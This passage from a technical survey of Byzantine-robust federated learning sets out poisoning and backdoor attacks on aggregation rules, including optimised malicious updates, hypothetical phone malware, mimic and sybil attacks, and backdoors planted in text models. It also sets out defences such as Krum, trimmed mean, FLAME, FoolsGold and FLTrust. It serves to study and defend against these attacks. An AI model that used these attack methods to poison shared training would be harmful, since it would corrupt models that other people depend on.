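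Xie and colleagues analyze the worst case, in which just under half of the clients are malicious. They prove that the attacker can reverse the median if the mean honest update in every parameter is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{h-1}$, where $h$ is the number of honest clients and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their updates. With 13 honest clients out of 25, this threshold is 0.29 standard deviations. As the model improves, the mean shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients remain, so the attack gets easier and the mean eventually falls below the threshold.

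The best choice of $\varepsilon$ for the attacker depends on the server's aggregation rule. Against the median, a large value keeps the malicious updates clearly on the wrong side. Against Krum, it has to be small, so that the identical malicious updates form a tight cluster near the honest ones. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the attack defeated the median with 12 malicious clients and Krum with 11. Krum withstood $\varepsilon = 10$ but failed at $\varepsilon = 1$ and below. In both tests, the attacker controlled nearly half of the clients and could see every honest update.

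### Attacks fitted to one aggregation rule

An attacker who knows the rule can calculate the best update. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, set this up as an optimisation problem. Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter $j$ would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. Let $w$ be the model the server would have produced and $w'$ the one it produces under attack. The attacker chooses the malicious updates to maximise

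$$s^{\mathsf T}(w - w') ,$$

which adds up how far each parameter ends up on the wrong side of where it should have gone.

Against Krum, the attacker submits the model $w_t - \lambda s$, which moves every parameter the wrong way by the same amount $\lambda$. The attacker starts with an upper bound on $\lambda$ and halves it until a simulated run of Krum selects the malicious model. The other malicious clients send near-copies so that this model has close neighbours.

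Against the median or a trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the honest range, in the direction opposite to the one the parameter would otherwise move. This works even if the server discards them, because it then keeps honest values at that end that it would have dropped. In the ten-client example, suppose the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If all ten clients are honest and the tenth sends 1.0, the server drops 0.8 and 1.2, and the remaining eight average 1.0. If the tenth instead sends 0.7, the server drops 0.7 and 1.2 but keeps the honest 0.8, so the average falls to 0.975.

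In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker sees every client's update. In a weaker version, it sees only updates from the clients it controls and uses their mean to guess which way each parameter is moving. It then picks values three to four standard deviations from that mean so that they fall outside the range of honest clients' values. The table shows the error rate of a neural network on handwritten digits when 20 of 100 clients are malicious.

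| Server's rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attacker sees its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Seeing the honest clients' updates helped the attacker little against Krum and more against the trimmed mean. The attacks did the most damage to Krum because it uses a single client's model as the global model. All three rules have proved limits on their error under certain assumptions, but Fang and colleagues point out that these limits describe how error shrinks as data grow and leave out constant factors, which can be large enough to make a model useless. The attacker doesn't always need to know which rule is in use, since updates designed for one rule also harmed others, to varying degrees.

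### Min-Max and Min-Sum

A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation have a common form, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes as the honest mean plus a multiple of an attack vector. The vector consists of the standard deviations in one attack and of the reversed mean in the other. In both, the attacker fixes the multiple in advance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), instead compute it afresh each round from how much the honest updates differ. The malicious update is

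$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar{\Delta} + \gamma\,p ,$$

where $p$ is a direction that the attacker chooses, for instance the reversed mean scaled to length one, $-\bar{\Delta}/\lVert\bar{\Delta}\rVert$. The Min-Max attack uses the largest $\gamma$ for which

$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert ,$$

with $i$ and $j$ running over the honest clients. The malicious update is then never further from an honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the total distance instead:

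$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert .$$

For both attacks, the attacker needs the honest clients' updates, or an estimate of them based on the clients it controls, but does not need to know the aggregation rule.

In the ten-client example, the two honest updates farthest apart are 0.8 and 1.2, so Min-Max can go no lower than 0.8. A large model gives the attacker much more room. Suppose each honest update deviates from the mean by a length $r$, in a direction at right angles to $p$ and to every other honest client's deviation. Two honest updates are then $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. The malicious update is $\sqrt{\gamma^2 + r^2}$ from each of them, so the attacker can go as far as $\gamma = r$. At that distance, the malicious update looks no more unusual than an honest one. But the malicious clients all deviate in the same direction,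 so their deviations add up in the average, while the honest ones partly cancel.

Whether this does any harm depends on how $r$ compares with the length of the mean update. If a share $f$ of the clients is malicious and the server takes a plain average, the result is

$$\left(1 - \frac{f\,\gamma}{\lVert \bar{\Delta} \rVert}\right)\bar{\Delta} .$$

If 20% of clients are malicious, $\gamma$ has to be five times the length of the mean update to stop training. It won't be that large if the honest clients mostly agree.

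*FedReview* (2024) reports this problem. In its tests of practical federated learning, Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective even when the server had no defence, because $\gamma$ was too small to cancel the honest updates. Earlier evaluations had usually used single gradients or updates from only a few training steps. A likely explanation is that a gradient from one small batch is mostly noise, which leaves room for a larger $\gamma$, whereas longer training on each client brings out what the clients' data have in common. Researchers still use both attacks as standard tests, including in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, so a defence that withstands them may have faced only a weak attack.

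### Attackers who do not communicate

Most of these attacks on robust rules assume that malicious clients work together. The clients pool their honest results to estimate means and standard deviations, then all send the same update or close variants of it. In a system of phones, this would require infected devices to exchange data in every round, which security software might notice.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes this requirement. It describes hypothetical malware that infects many phones, waits until a phone takes part in federated training and then alters that phone's update. Each infected phone has access only to its own data, its training code and the shared models it has received. It computes an honest update, then applies a perturbation vector fixed in advance, multiplied by a scale that it estimates from the sequence of shared models. That sequence gives some indication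 of how large normal changes are, and the phone needs to contact only the server to receive it.

Mouri and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences on six data sets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. The attacker did not need to know which defence the server used. A server with a small trusted data set could reduce the harm, but Mouri and colleagues object that holding such data goes against the purpose of federated learning.

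Bhagoji's attacker also worked alone, but it was a single client that wanted one picture misclassified. In XFED, many clients independently lower the model's overall accuracy, and their efforts have to add up. This works without communication during training because the attacker coordinated the clients beforehand. All copies of the malware have the same goal, and they could all contain the same perturbation vector. The attack still meets the formal definition of non-collusive, which allows clients to share information they had before the round, such as the malware's code.

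The attack also requires many compromised clients. Mouri and colleagues, citing earlier work, say a successful attack typically needs about 20% of clients, which would mean 200,000 infected phones in a system of a million. They consider this achievable with malware, although *Back to the Drawing Board* had already questioned how well the attackers assumed in such research match those in real systems.

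## Robust aggregation: combining updates when some are false

Choosing different weights doesn't stop one client from dictating the result of an average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i$ with fixed weights $\lambda_i$ other than zero. If the last of $n$ clients wants the result to be $U$, it sends

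$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big),$$

and this equation has a solution for every $U$. The server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but only if it already knew which client to exclude. A robust aggregation rule therefore has to work out from the updates themselves how much each should count.

If the server uses the single update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, it can tolerate one malicious client but not two working together. Suppose eight honest clients each send 1.0 and two malicious clients send −98 and −10. The average of all ten is exactly −10, and the average is always the point with the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks −10. The update of −98 had no chance of being picked, but it moved the average to the other malicious client's value.

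### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues solve this by ignoring distant updates when they score each one. Their rule, Krum, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If the server wants to withstand $f$ Byzantine clients, it gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and the server discards the rest. In the example with two attackers, $f = 2$ and each update is compared with its six nearest neighbours. An honest update scores 0 and the −10 scores $6 \times 11^2 = 726$. In the standing example, with nine honest updates between 0.8 and 1.2 and a tenth of −19, an update of 1.0 scores 0.08 and the −19 about 2,800, so Krum returns 1.0.

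Krum's proof depends on scoring each update by its distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. An honest update has $n-1$ others to compare with, so its score leaves out the $f+1$ farthest. At most $f$ are Byzantine, so at least one of those left out is honest, and every update that counts is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest updates therefore limit an honest client's score. A malicious update can win only if its score is no higher than any honest update's, and if $2f + 2 < n$, its nearest neighbours must include honest updates, so it has to be near them to win. The condition allows three Byzantine clients out of ten, but a group of four hospitals is too small for Krum to tolerate even one.

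The theorem itself concerns direction. Let $h = n-f$ be the number of honest clients, $g$ the expected honest update, $d$ the number of parameters and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of honest updates in each parameter, so that $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical length of an honest client's deviation from $g$. If

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta^2 = 2h + \frac{2f\,\big((f+1)(h-1)-1\big)}{h-f-2},$$

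then Krum's result points, on average, within 90 degrees of $g$. With ten clients and $f=1$, $\eta$ is 4.8. With 100 clients and $f=20$ it is 36, so an honest client's typical error must be less than a thirty-sixth of the length of the true update. Clients can reduce their error by using larger batches, but $g$ also shrinks as the model improves, and at some point the condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues accordingly interpret their convergence result as a guarantee that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. They do not show that the model there is a good one. Inside that region, attackers can use the noise to bias Krum's choice, as several of the attacks in the previous section do.

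Krum also discards every update but one, whereas Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes a small change to Krum's score, leaving out $f$ updates instead of $f+1$. With this change, Krum tolerates any number of Byzantine clients below $n/2$, or up to four out of ten.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean removes a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end. In the ten-client example the sorted values are

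$$-19,\; 0.8,\; 0.9,\; 0.9,\; 1.0,\; 1.0,\; 1.0,\; 1.1,\; 1.1,\; 1.2 .$$

The two middle values are both 1.0, so the median is 1.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trimmed mean drops −19 and 1.2, and the other eight values average 0.975. An update of 0.7 gave the same 0.975 in the previous section. Once a value is the lowest in the list, lowering it further changes neither the median nor the trimmed mean.

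Yin and colleagues also calculated how much accuracy this protection costs. Suppose each of $n$ clients holds $N$ examples drawn from the same distribution, and a share $\delta$ of the clients is Byzantine. For losses with a single, well-curved minimum, the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

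for the trimmed mean. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from $nN$ examples. The first is the attackers' contribution, and recruiting more clients doesn't reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. With 100 clients, 400 examples each and 10% malicious, both terms equal 0.005. No algorithm can improve on this rate. The median has an additional term of $1/N$, which matters when clients have few examples, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. In return, it tolerates more irregular gradients and the server doesn't have to choose $\beta$.

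In one test with handwritten digits, two of 40 machines relabelled every digit $y$ as $9-y$. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, but it was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

The formula above leaves out the number of parameters, $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, if one assumes only that the honest updates have bounded covariance, the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than that of the best known methods, or a thousand times larger for a model with a million parameters.

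### Geometric median and Bulyan

The geometric median treats each update as a whole. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) defines it as the point $v$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \lVert v - \Delta_i \rVert ,$$

with positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. Minimising squared distances would give the average, in which an update pulls harder the further away it is. Here every update pulls with a force that depends only on its weight. With a single parameter and equal weights, the result is the ordinary median, so the ten-client example again gives 1.0.

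In many dimensions no formula gives this point, so the server approaches it in steps. It starts from a guess, weights each update by $\alpha_i$ divided by its distance from the guess, takes the weighted average as its next guess, and repeats. In the example, the first guess is the plain average, −1. The −19 is 18 away and the honest updates are about 2 away, so each honest update gets roughly nine times the weight, and the next guess is 0.75. *FedSECA* (2024) uses three such steps in its tests.

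Rules that compare whole updates have their own weakness, which *Cronus* (2019) describes for Krum. Small differences in many parameters add up to a large distance, and an attacker can put all of that distance into one parameter. If a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each, an honest update is typically at a distance of 1 from the mean. An attacker can send the exact mean in all parameters but one and change that one by 1, which is a thousand standard deviations. By Krum's distance measure, this update is about as close to the honest ones as they are to one another.

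Bulyan guards against this in two stages, described in *FedGraM* (2025). The server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, moving one update into a selected set each time, until the set holds $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it. The second stage can remove an extreme value in one parameter that the first stage let through. With ten clients and $f=1$, the server selects eight updates and averages six values, which gives about 1.0.

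Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f+3$ clients to withstand $f$ malicious ones, so fewer than a quarter of the clients can be malicious, and withstanding even one takes at least seven clients. Baruch and colleagues point out that a shift small enough to get past Krum and the trimmed mean will also get past Bulyan, which combines the two.

### What the proofs assume

These rules differ in detail, but their guarantees depend on much the same conditions:

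- All updates are vectors with the same parameters in the same order, and every honest one estimates the same quantity. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient. Without a common target, the middle of the updates has no particular meaning.
- The malicious share stays below a known limit. Krum and Bulyan need $f$, and the trimmed mean needs a $\beta$ at least as large as the malicious share. The median requires no such setting, but it still needs an honest majority.
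- Honest updates cluster tightly around their mean, and their distribution is not too lopsided.

In the ten-client example, the limit is too low if a second client also sends −19 in place of its honest 1.2. Trimming one value at each end then leaves one −19 in the list, and the mean of the rest falls to −1.54, while the median falls only to 0.95.

A server may give clients with more data more weight in a robust rule, as it does in plain averaging. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of small groups of hospitals, finds that the limit on malicious clients then applies to their share of the data instead of their number. This matters most in small groups, where one hospital can hold more than half the total weight and so determine the weighted geometric median whatever the others send.

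Honest updates can fail to cluster as required even when every client draws from the same data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a model on handwritten digits with no attackers. Half the images showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on, and each of 16 clients computed its gradient from a single image. With the median or the geometric median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the combined share of the two most common digits. Gradients from the other eight digits were always outliers, so the model never learned those digits. Larger batches fix this when clients have similar data, because each batch then contains a mixture of digits.

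### Honest clients with different data

Larger batches don't help if one client's data contains only the digit 1 and another's only the digit 7. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example in which about half the clients send +1 and the other half send −1. The true mean is close to zero, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1, because no single client represents the whole group.

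An attacker can exploit this without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, all malicious clients choose one honest client and copy its update in every round. The server can't filter out the copies by their values because they are identical to an honest update. Suppose ten honest clients send +1, ten send −1, and five malicious clients copy one of the +1s. The copies move the average from 0 to only 0.2, but they move the median from 0 to 1.

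In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with $s=2$, about half of the pairs contain a +1 and a −1 and average 0. Roughly 35% average +1 and 15% average −1, so the median is usually 0.

Averaging in groups of $s$ divides the variance among honest inputs by $s$, but it can also multiply the malicious share by up to $s$, because one malicious client contaminates its entire group. If five of 25 clients are malicious, they can affect five of 13 pairs, or 38%. With groups of three, they could affect five of nine, which is a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $s$, bucketing gives Krum a guarantee when the malicious share is below a quarter, and gives the two medians a guarantee when it is below a half.

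Centred clipping, from the same group's work on history, takes a different approach and shortens distant updates instead of discarding them. The server starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, and computes

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert}\right).$$

Any update further than $\tau$ from the guess counts as if it were $\tau$ away in the same direction. With a guess of 1.0 and $\tau = 0.5$ in the ten-client example, the update of −19 counts as 0.5 and the result is 0.95. No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step, but an honest client with unusual data still has some influence.

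The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of models trained on handwritten digits when clients had different data. In the two columns without an attack, some digits were much rarer than others. In the two columns with the mimic attack, all digits were equally common, and five of 25 clients were malicious.

| Server's rule | No attack | No attack, pairs | Mimic | Mimic, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
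| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped the three rules based on finding a middle, though Krum still performed poorly under attack. None of the robust rules beat plain averaging against the mimic attack, but a single enlarged update would still ruin a plain average, so the robust rules' advantage depends on which attacks a server faces.

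The proof for centred clipping is much weaker than these results. It covers malicious shares of up to 10%, and at 10% it allows an error about 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The server also has to choose $\tau$, which should depend on how much honest updates differ, and they leave how to set it automatically as an open problem.

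### Small biases and the use of history

The rules so far use no information from earlier rounds, except when centred clipping chooses its starting point. This leaves them vulnerable to the small constant shifts described in the previous section, which add up over many rounds while the errors in honest updates largely cancel out.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no better formula for a single round can solve this. They consider every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' updates within each round, which includes any method that doesn't track who sent what. For each such method there is a learning problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least an amount proportional to

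$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Training for longer doesn't remove this error.

Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1} .$$

Here $g_t$ is the client's gradient in round $t$, and $\beta$ now sets how slowly old gradients fade. With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. By their estimate, this cuts the variance of honest messages to a hundredth and their standard deviation to a tenth. A constant shift doesn't shrink, so a shift of 0.34 standard deviations that could get past the median would now be 3.4 standard deviations from the honest mean, where a robust rule can limit the damage. Any robust rule that meets their definition can use this method.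 In tests on CIFAR-10 photos with five malicious clients out of 25, centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even against the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues.

Momentum requires the same clients to take part over many rounds. Hospitals that join every round can do this, but phones that take part once and carry no identifier cannot, so the defence is unavailable in the systems where the server knows least about its clients. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that use history.

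### The error that remains

Momentum averages out noise within each client, but not lasting differences between clients' data. For example, nine clients might have data that favour a parameter value of 0, while a tenth client's data appear to favour 10. Under a squared loss, the best shared value is 1 if the tenth client is an honest hospital with unusual patients, and 0 if it is malicious. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it computes from them will be off by at least 0.5 in one case.

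Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a general lower bound. Let $\zeta^2$ be the limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's true gradient and the mean honest gradient. For any algorithm there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient, which would be zero at the optimum, is at least of order

$$\delta\,\zeta^2 .$$

More computation or a cleverer rule cannot push the error below this bound, and their own method, which combines momentum with a robust rule, reaches an error of the same order. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that a fixed limit on how much honest clients differ, such as $\zeta^2$, excludes even ordinary least-squares regression. Using a broader measure of these differences, they show that the share of malicious clients an algorithm can tolerate is below one half.

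Models large enough to fit every honest client's data at once are an exception. Their honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates becomes easier to spot as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum if honest gradients differ from their mean by at most $B$ times the mean's length and $B^2 < 1/(60\,c\,\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule and $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. Their earlier proof for centred clipping gives $c = 4{,}000$. With 10% of clients malicious, honest gradients could then differ from their mean by only about 0.6% of its length, which will rarely hold when clients have different data. The present proof therefore gives little assurance for a real system, though a smaller constant would relax the condition.

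### When the malicious share changes

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, try to do without a known limit on the malicious share. Their attackers decide afresh in each round whether to poison or behave honestly, so a server that always removes the same number of updates will discard honest work in some rounds and admit poison in others. EnCAgg instead assumes that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. It works in four steps:

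1. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, so that each becomes a point on a plane.
2. It groups nearby points, using the distance between two of the known honest clients to decide what counts as near. It keeps the honest group and, for the moment, isolated points.
3. A small generative model adds artificial points around the edge of the honest group. These can form a bridge to an isolated client that is honest but has unusual data.
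4. The server groups the points again and averages the real updates that now belong to the honest group.

Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier rules on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and news recommendation, whether few or many clients are malicious. The method replaces one piece of prior knowledge with another, since somebody has to establish which clients are honest and ensure that attackers don't compromise them later. It also assumes that malicious updates differ more from honest ones than honest ones differ from each other. The mimic attack violates this assumption because it submits an exact copy of an honest client's update.

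## Screening clients, limiting their influence and using trusted data

A robust rule can't remove a malicious update that looks honest, but the server can still limit how far any single update moves the model. The simplest way is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its length, $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$, and the server shortens every update that is longer than a bound $M$:

$$\Delta_k' = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\; \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)} .$$

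With $M = 1.5$ in the ten-client example, the update of −19 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.75 instead of −1.

If the server averages $n$ clients' updates with equal weights, one clipped client adds a vector of length at most $M/n$. With 1,000 clients and $M = 3$, that is 0.003. Replacing an honest update, also of length at most 3, with a malicious one can therefore move the average by at most 0.006. But these shifts can add up. Fifty malicious clients that always send updates in the same direction could move the model by 3 within 20 rounds if honest updates didn't counteract them.

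Ziteng Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. One of the 30 clients in each round was malicious and tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. The attacker knew the bound and trained its backdoor to fit within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and hardly affected normal accuracy, while a bound of 5 was too loose to stop it. Adding a little random noise to every parameter made the bound of 5 more effective, presumably because noise blurs the small, precise changes that a backdoor depends on. They offer no method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise.

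Other tests were less encouraging. When *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment on Reddit comments, a bound of 10 still left three backdoors working about 62%, 60% and 70% of the time, and adding noise lowered the first two only to 57% and 55%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor survived clipping and noise when 50 of 1,000 participants in a round were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

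Clipping fails against backdoors that need only a small update. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changes only the parameters that represent a few rare words. With the tightest clipping bound that left normal accuracy intact, this backdoor ended up almost as strong as without clipping. *FTA* (2023) uses a flexible trigger instead of a fixed one. It needs a much smaller update than earlier attacks and also got past clipping.

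### FLAME: filter, clip, add noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine clipping and noise with a filter that looks at direction. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine of the angle between every pair of updates. Enlarging an update doesn't change its angle to the others.
2. A clustering algorithm looks for one group of similar updates that contains more than half of the clients. The server discards all updates outside it.
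3. The server computes the median length $S$ of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and clips the remaining updates to $S$.
4. It averages them and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to each parameter.

Earlier filters split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This removes honest clients when nobody is attacking, and an attacker who plants several different backdoors at once can get one of them into the larger group. FLAME treats everything outside the majority group as an outlier, however many backdoors there are. Using the median length $S$ as the bound also solves the problem of choosing one. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, $S$ stays within the range of honest lengths, and it shrinks as honest updates get shorter during training.

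The noise is meant to remove backdoors that get through the first three steps. Nguyen and colleagues base it on differential privacy, which limits how much one training example can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small probability $\delta$. If a model behaves almost the same with or without the poisoned examples, they argue, it has no backdoor. Their formula for the noise is

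$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

They prove the result only for linear models, and the proof assumes that a model's sensitivity to its data is roughly proportional to the length of its update. The numbers are a further problem. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so the noise in each single parameter would be almost five times as large as a typical client's entire update. In a model with a million parameters, $\lambda$ must be 0.001 or less if the noise as a whole is to be no longer than one such update. That corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 4,800, and a factor of $e^{4800}$ rules out nothing. Any protection at usable noise levels therefore has to come from what the noise does in practice. (A different design, in which separate groups of clients train separate models that vote, can give a certificate for ordinary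 neural networks.)

*FTA* reports that its attack also gets past FLAME. FLAME is also weak when clients' data differ, because the group its filter keeps need only contain a bare majority of clients, so the filter may discard honest clients with unusual data along with the attackers.

### Clients that resemble each other, or stop resembling themselves

An attacker who can open accounts freely can outnumber the honest clients with fake ones, called sybils, and then no majority rule will help. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each of which held all the examples of one digit. A single sybil that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two sybils raised this to 96.2%.

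Their defence, FoolsGold, reverses Krum's logic and distrusts similar updates, since honest clients with different data should differ and sybils share one goal. It works as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these sums.
2. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client. If an honest client happens to resemble a sybil, the server reduces that similarity score, because the sybil will usually resemble another sybil even more.
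3. Each client's provisional weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
4. A final function pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

With the standard setting, and when at least one client is unlike all the others, FoolsGold gives zero weight to clients with a similarity above about 0.62 and full weight to those below about 0.38. It doesn't need the number of sybils as an input. In one test, it stopped 990 sybils from overpowering ten honest clients. The main tests compared only current updates and didn't use the history in step 1.

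FoolsGold performed worst against a single attacker, which has no accomplice sending similar updates, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum. Two sybils can also disguise their similarity by sending $a_1 + \zeta$ and $a_2 - \zeta$ instead of $a_1$ and $a_2$, where $\zeta$ is random noise. The updates then look different, but when both get full weight, the noise cancels and the sum is unchanged.

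Honest clients can also be too similar, for instance two hospitals with much the same patients. The mimic attack from the previous section would be especially damaging here. If an attacker could copy one honest client's updates from the start, the two would have a similarity of 1, and FoolsGold would give both a weight of zero. The attacker could thus exclude a client of its choice at the loss of one sybil. FoolsGold is also hard to scale. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, each round already requires 499,500 comparisons.

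FLDetector compares each client with its own past: the server predicts a client's model from earlier models and flags the client if the prediction is far off over several rounds, as described in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025). This could catch a lone attacker that FoolsGold misses, but only if honest clients are predictable and the attacker is not. An attacker that poisons in the same way every round may be quite predictable. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients, and attributed the weakness of such defences to differences between clients' data. FLDetector also can't check phones that take part only once, because they have no earlier rounds to compare against.

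### FLTrust: a clean dataset on the server

All of these methods judge clients by what they send. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server its own point of reference, a small clean "root dataset" that the server's operator collects and labels. In the paper's tests, 100 examples were usually enough. For a keyboard model, employees can type the examples themselves, as Google has had its staff do for Gboard, according to Cao and colleagues.

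In each round the server trains on the root dataset just as a client would and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then gives every client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, or zero if that is negative:

$$T_k = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0 \rangle}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right).$$

Finally, it rescales all client updates to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them by trust score:

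$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k} \sum_k T_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k .$$

With a single parameter, the cosine is 1 if two updates have the same sign and −1 if they don't. If the update computed from the root dataset is 0.9 in the ten-client example, the nine honest updates each count as 0.9, the malicious update of −19 gets a score of zero, and the combined update is 0.9.

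Both parts of the formula are necessary. Removing the cut-off at zero raised the error on handwritten digits from 5% to 28%, even without an attack. Without the rescaling, an attacker who enlarged its updates raised the error to 94%. The clients' updates matter too, since a model trained on the root dataset alone had an error of 21%.

In a model with many parameters, an attacker can earn some trust by partly aligning its update with the server's update $\Delta_0$, and use the rest to push the model in a perpendicular direction. At an angle $\theta$ to $\Delta_0$, the attacker's score is $\cos\theta$ and its perpendicular push is $\sin\theta$ times the length of $\Delta_0$. The server multiplies the two, and the product is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the length of $\Delta_0$. The server then divides by the total score, so the attacker gains influence if honest clients score low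 because their data differ from the root dataset.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attacker who knew every update, including the server's, and optimised the malicious updates against FLTrust's formula. On CIFAR-10 photos, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, the error rose only from 18% to 20%. FLTrust withstood this attack on each of six datasets with at least 40% of clients malicious, and on some with 60%, where no rule that relies on an honest majority could work.

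These results depend on a representative root dataset. The table shows the error rate (%) on CIFAR-10 as a growing share of the 100 root examples comes from one of the ten classes. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

| Share of root data from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 |
| Optimised attack | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 |

At 80%, the defence ruined the model even without an attacker, probably because the server's update then mostly raises the score of the favoured class. Honest clients with other classes push against this, so their cosines turn negative and the server ignores them. FLTrust can cope with a moderate imbalance, but an operator who doesn't know what clients' data look like can't easily tell how large the imbalance is. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if someone poisons the root dataset.

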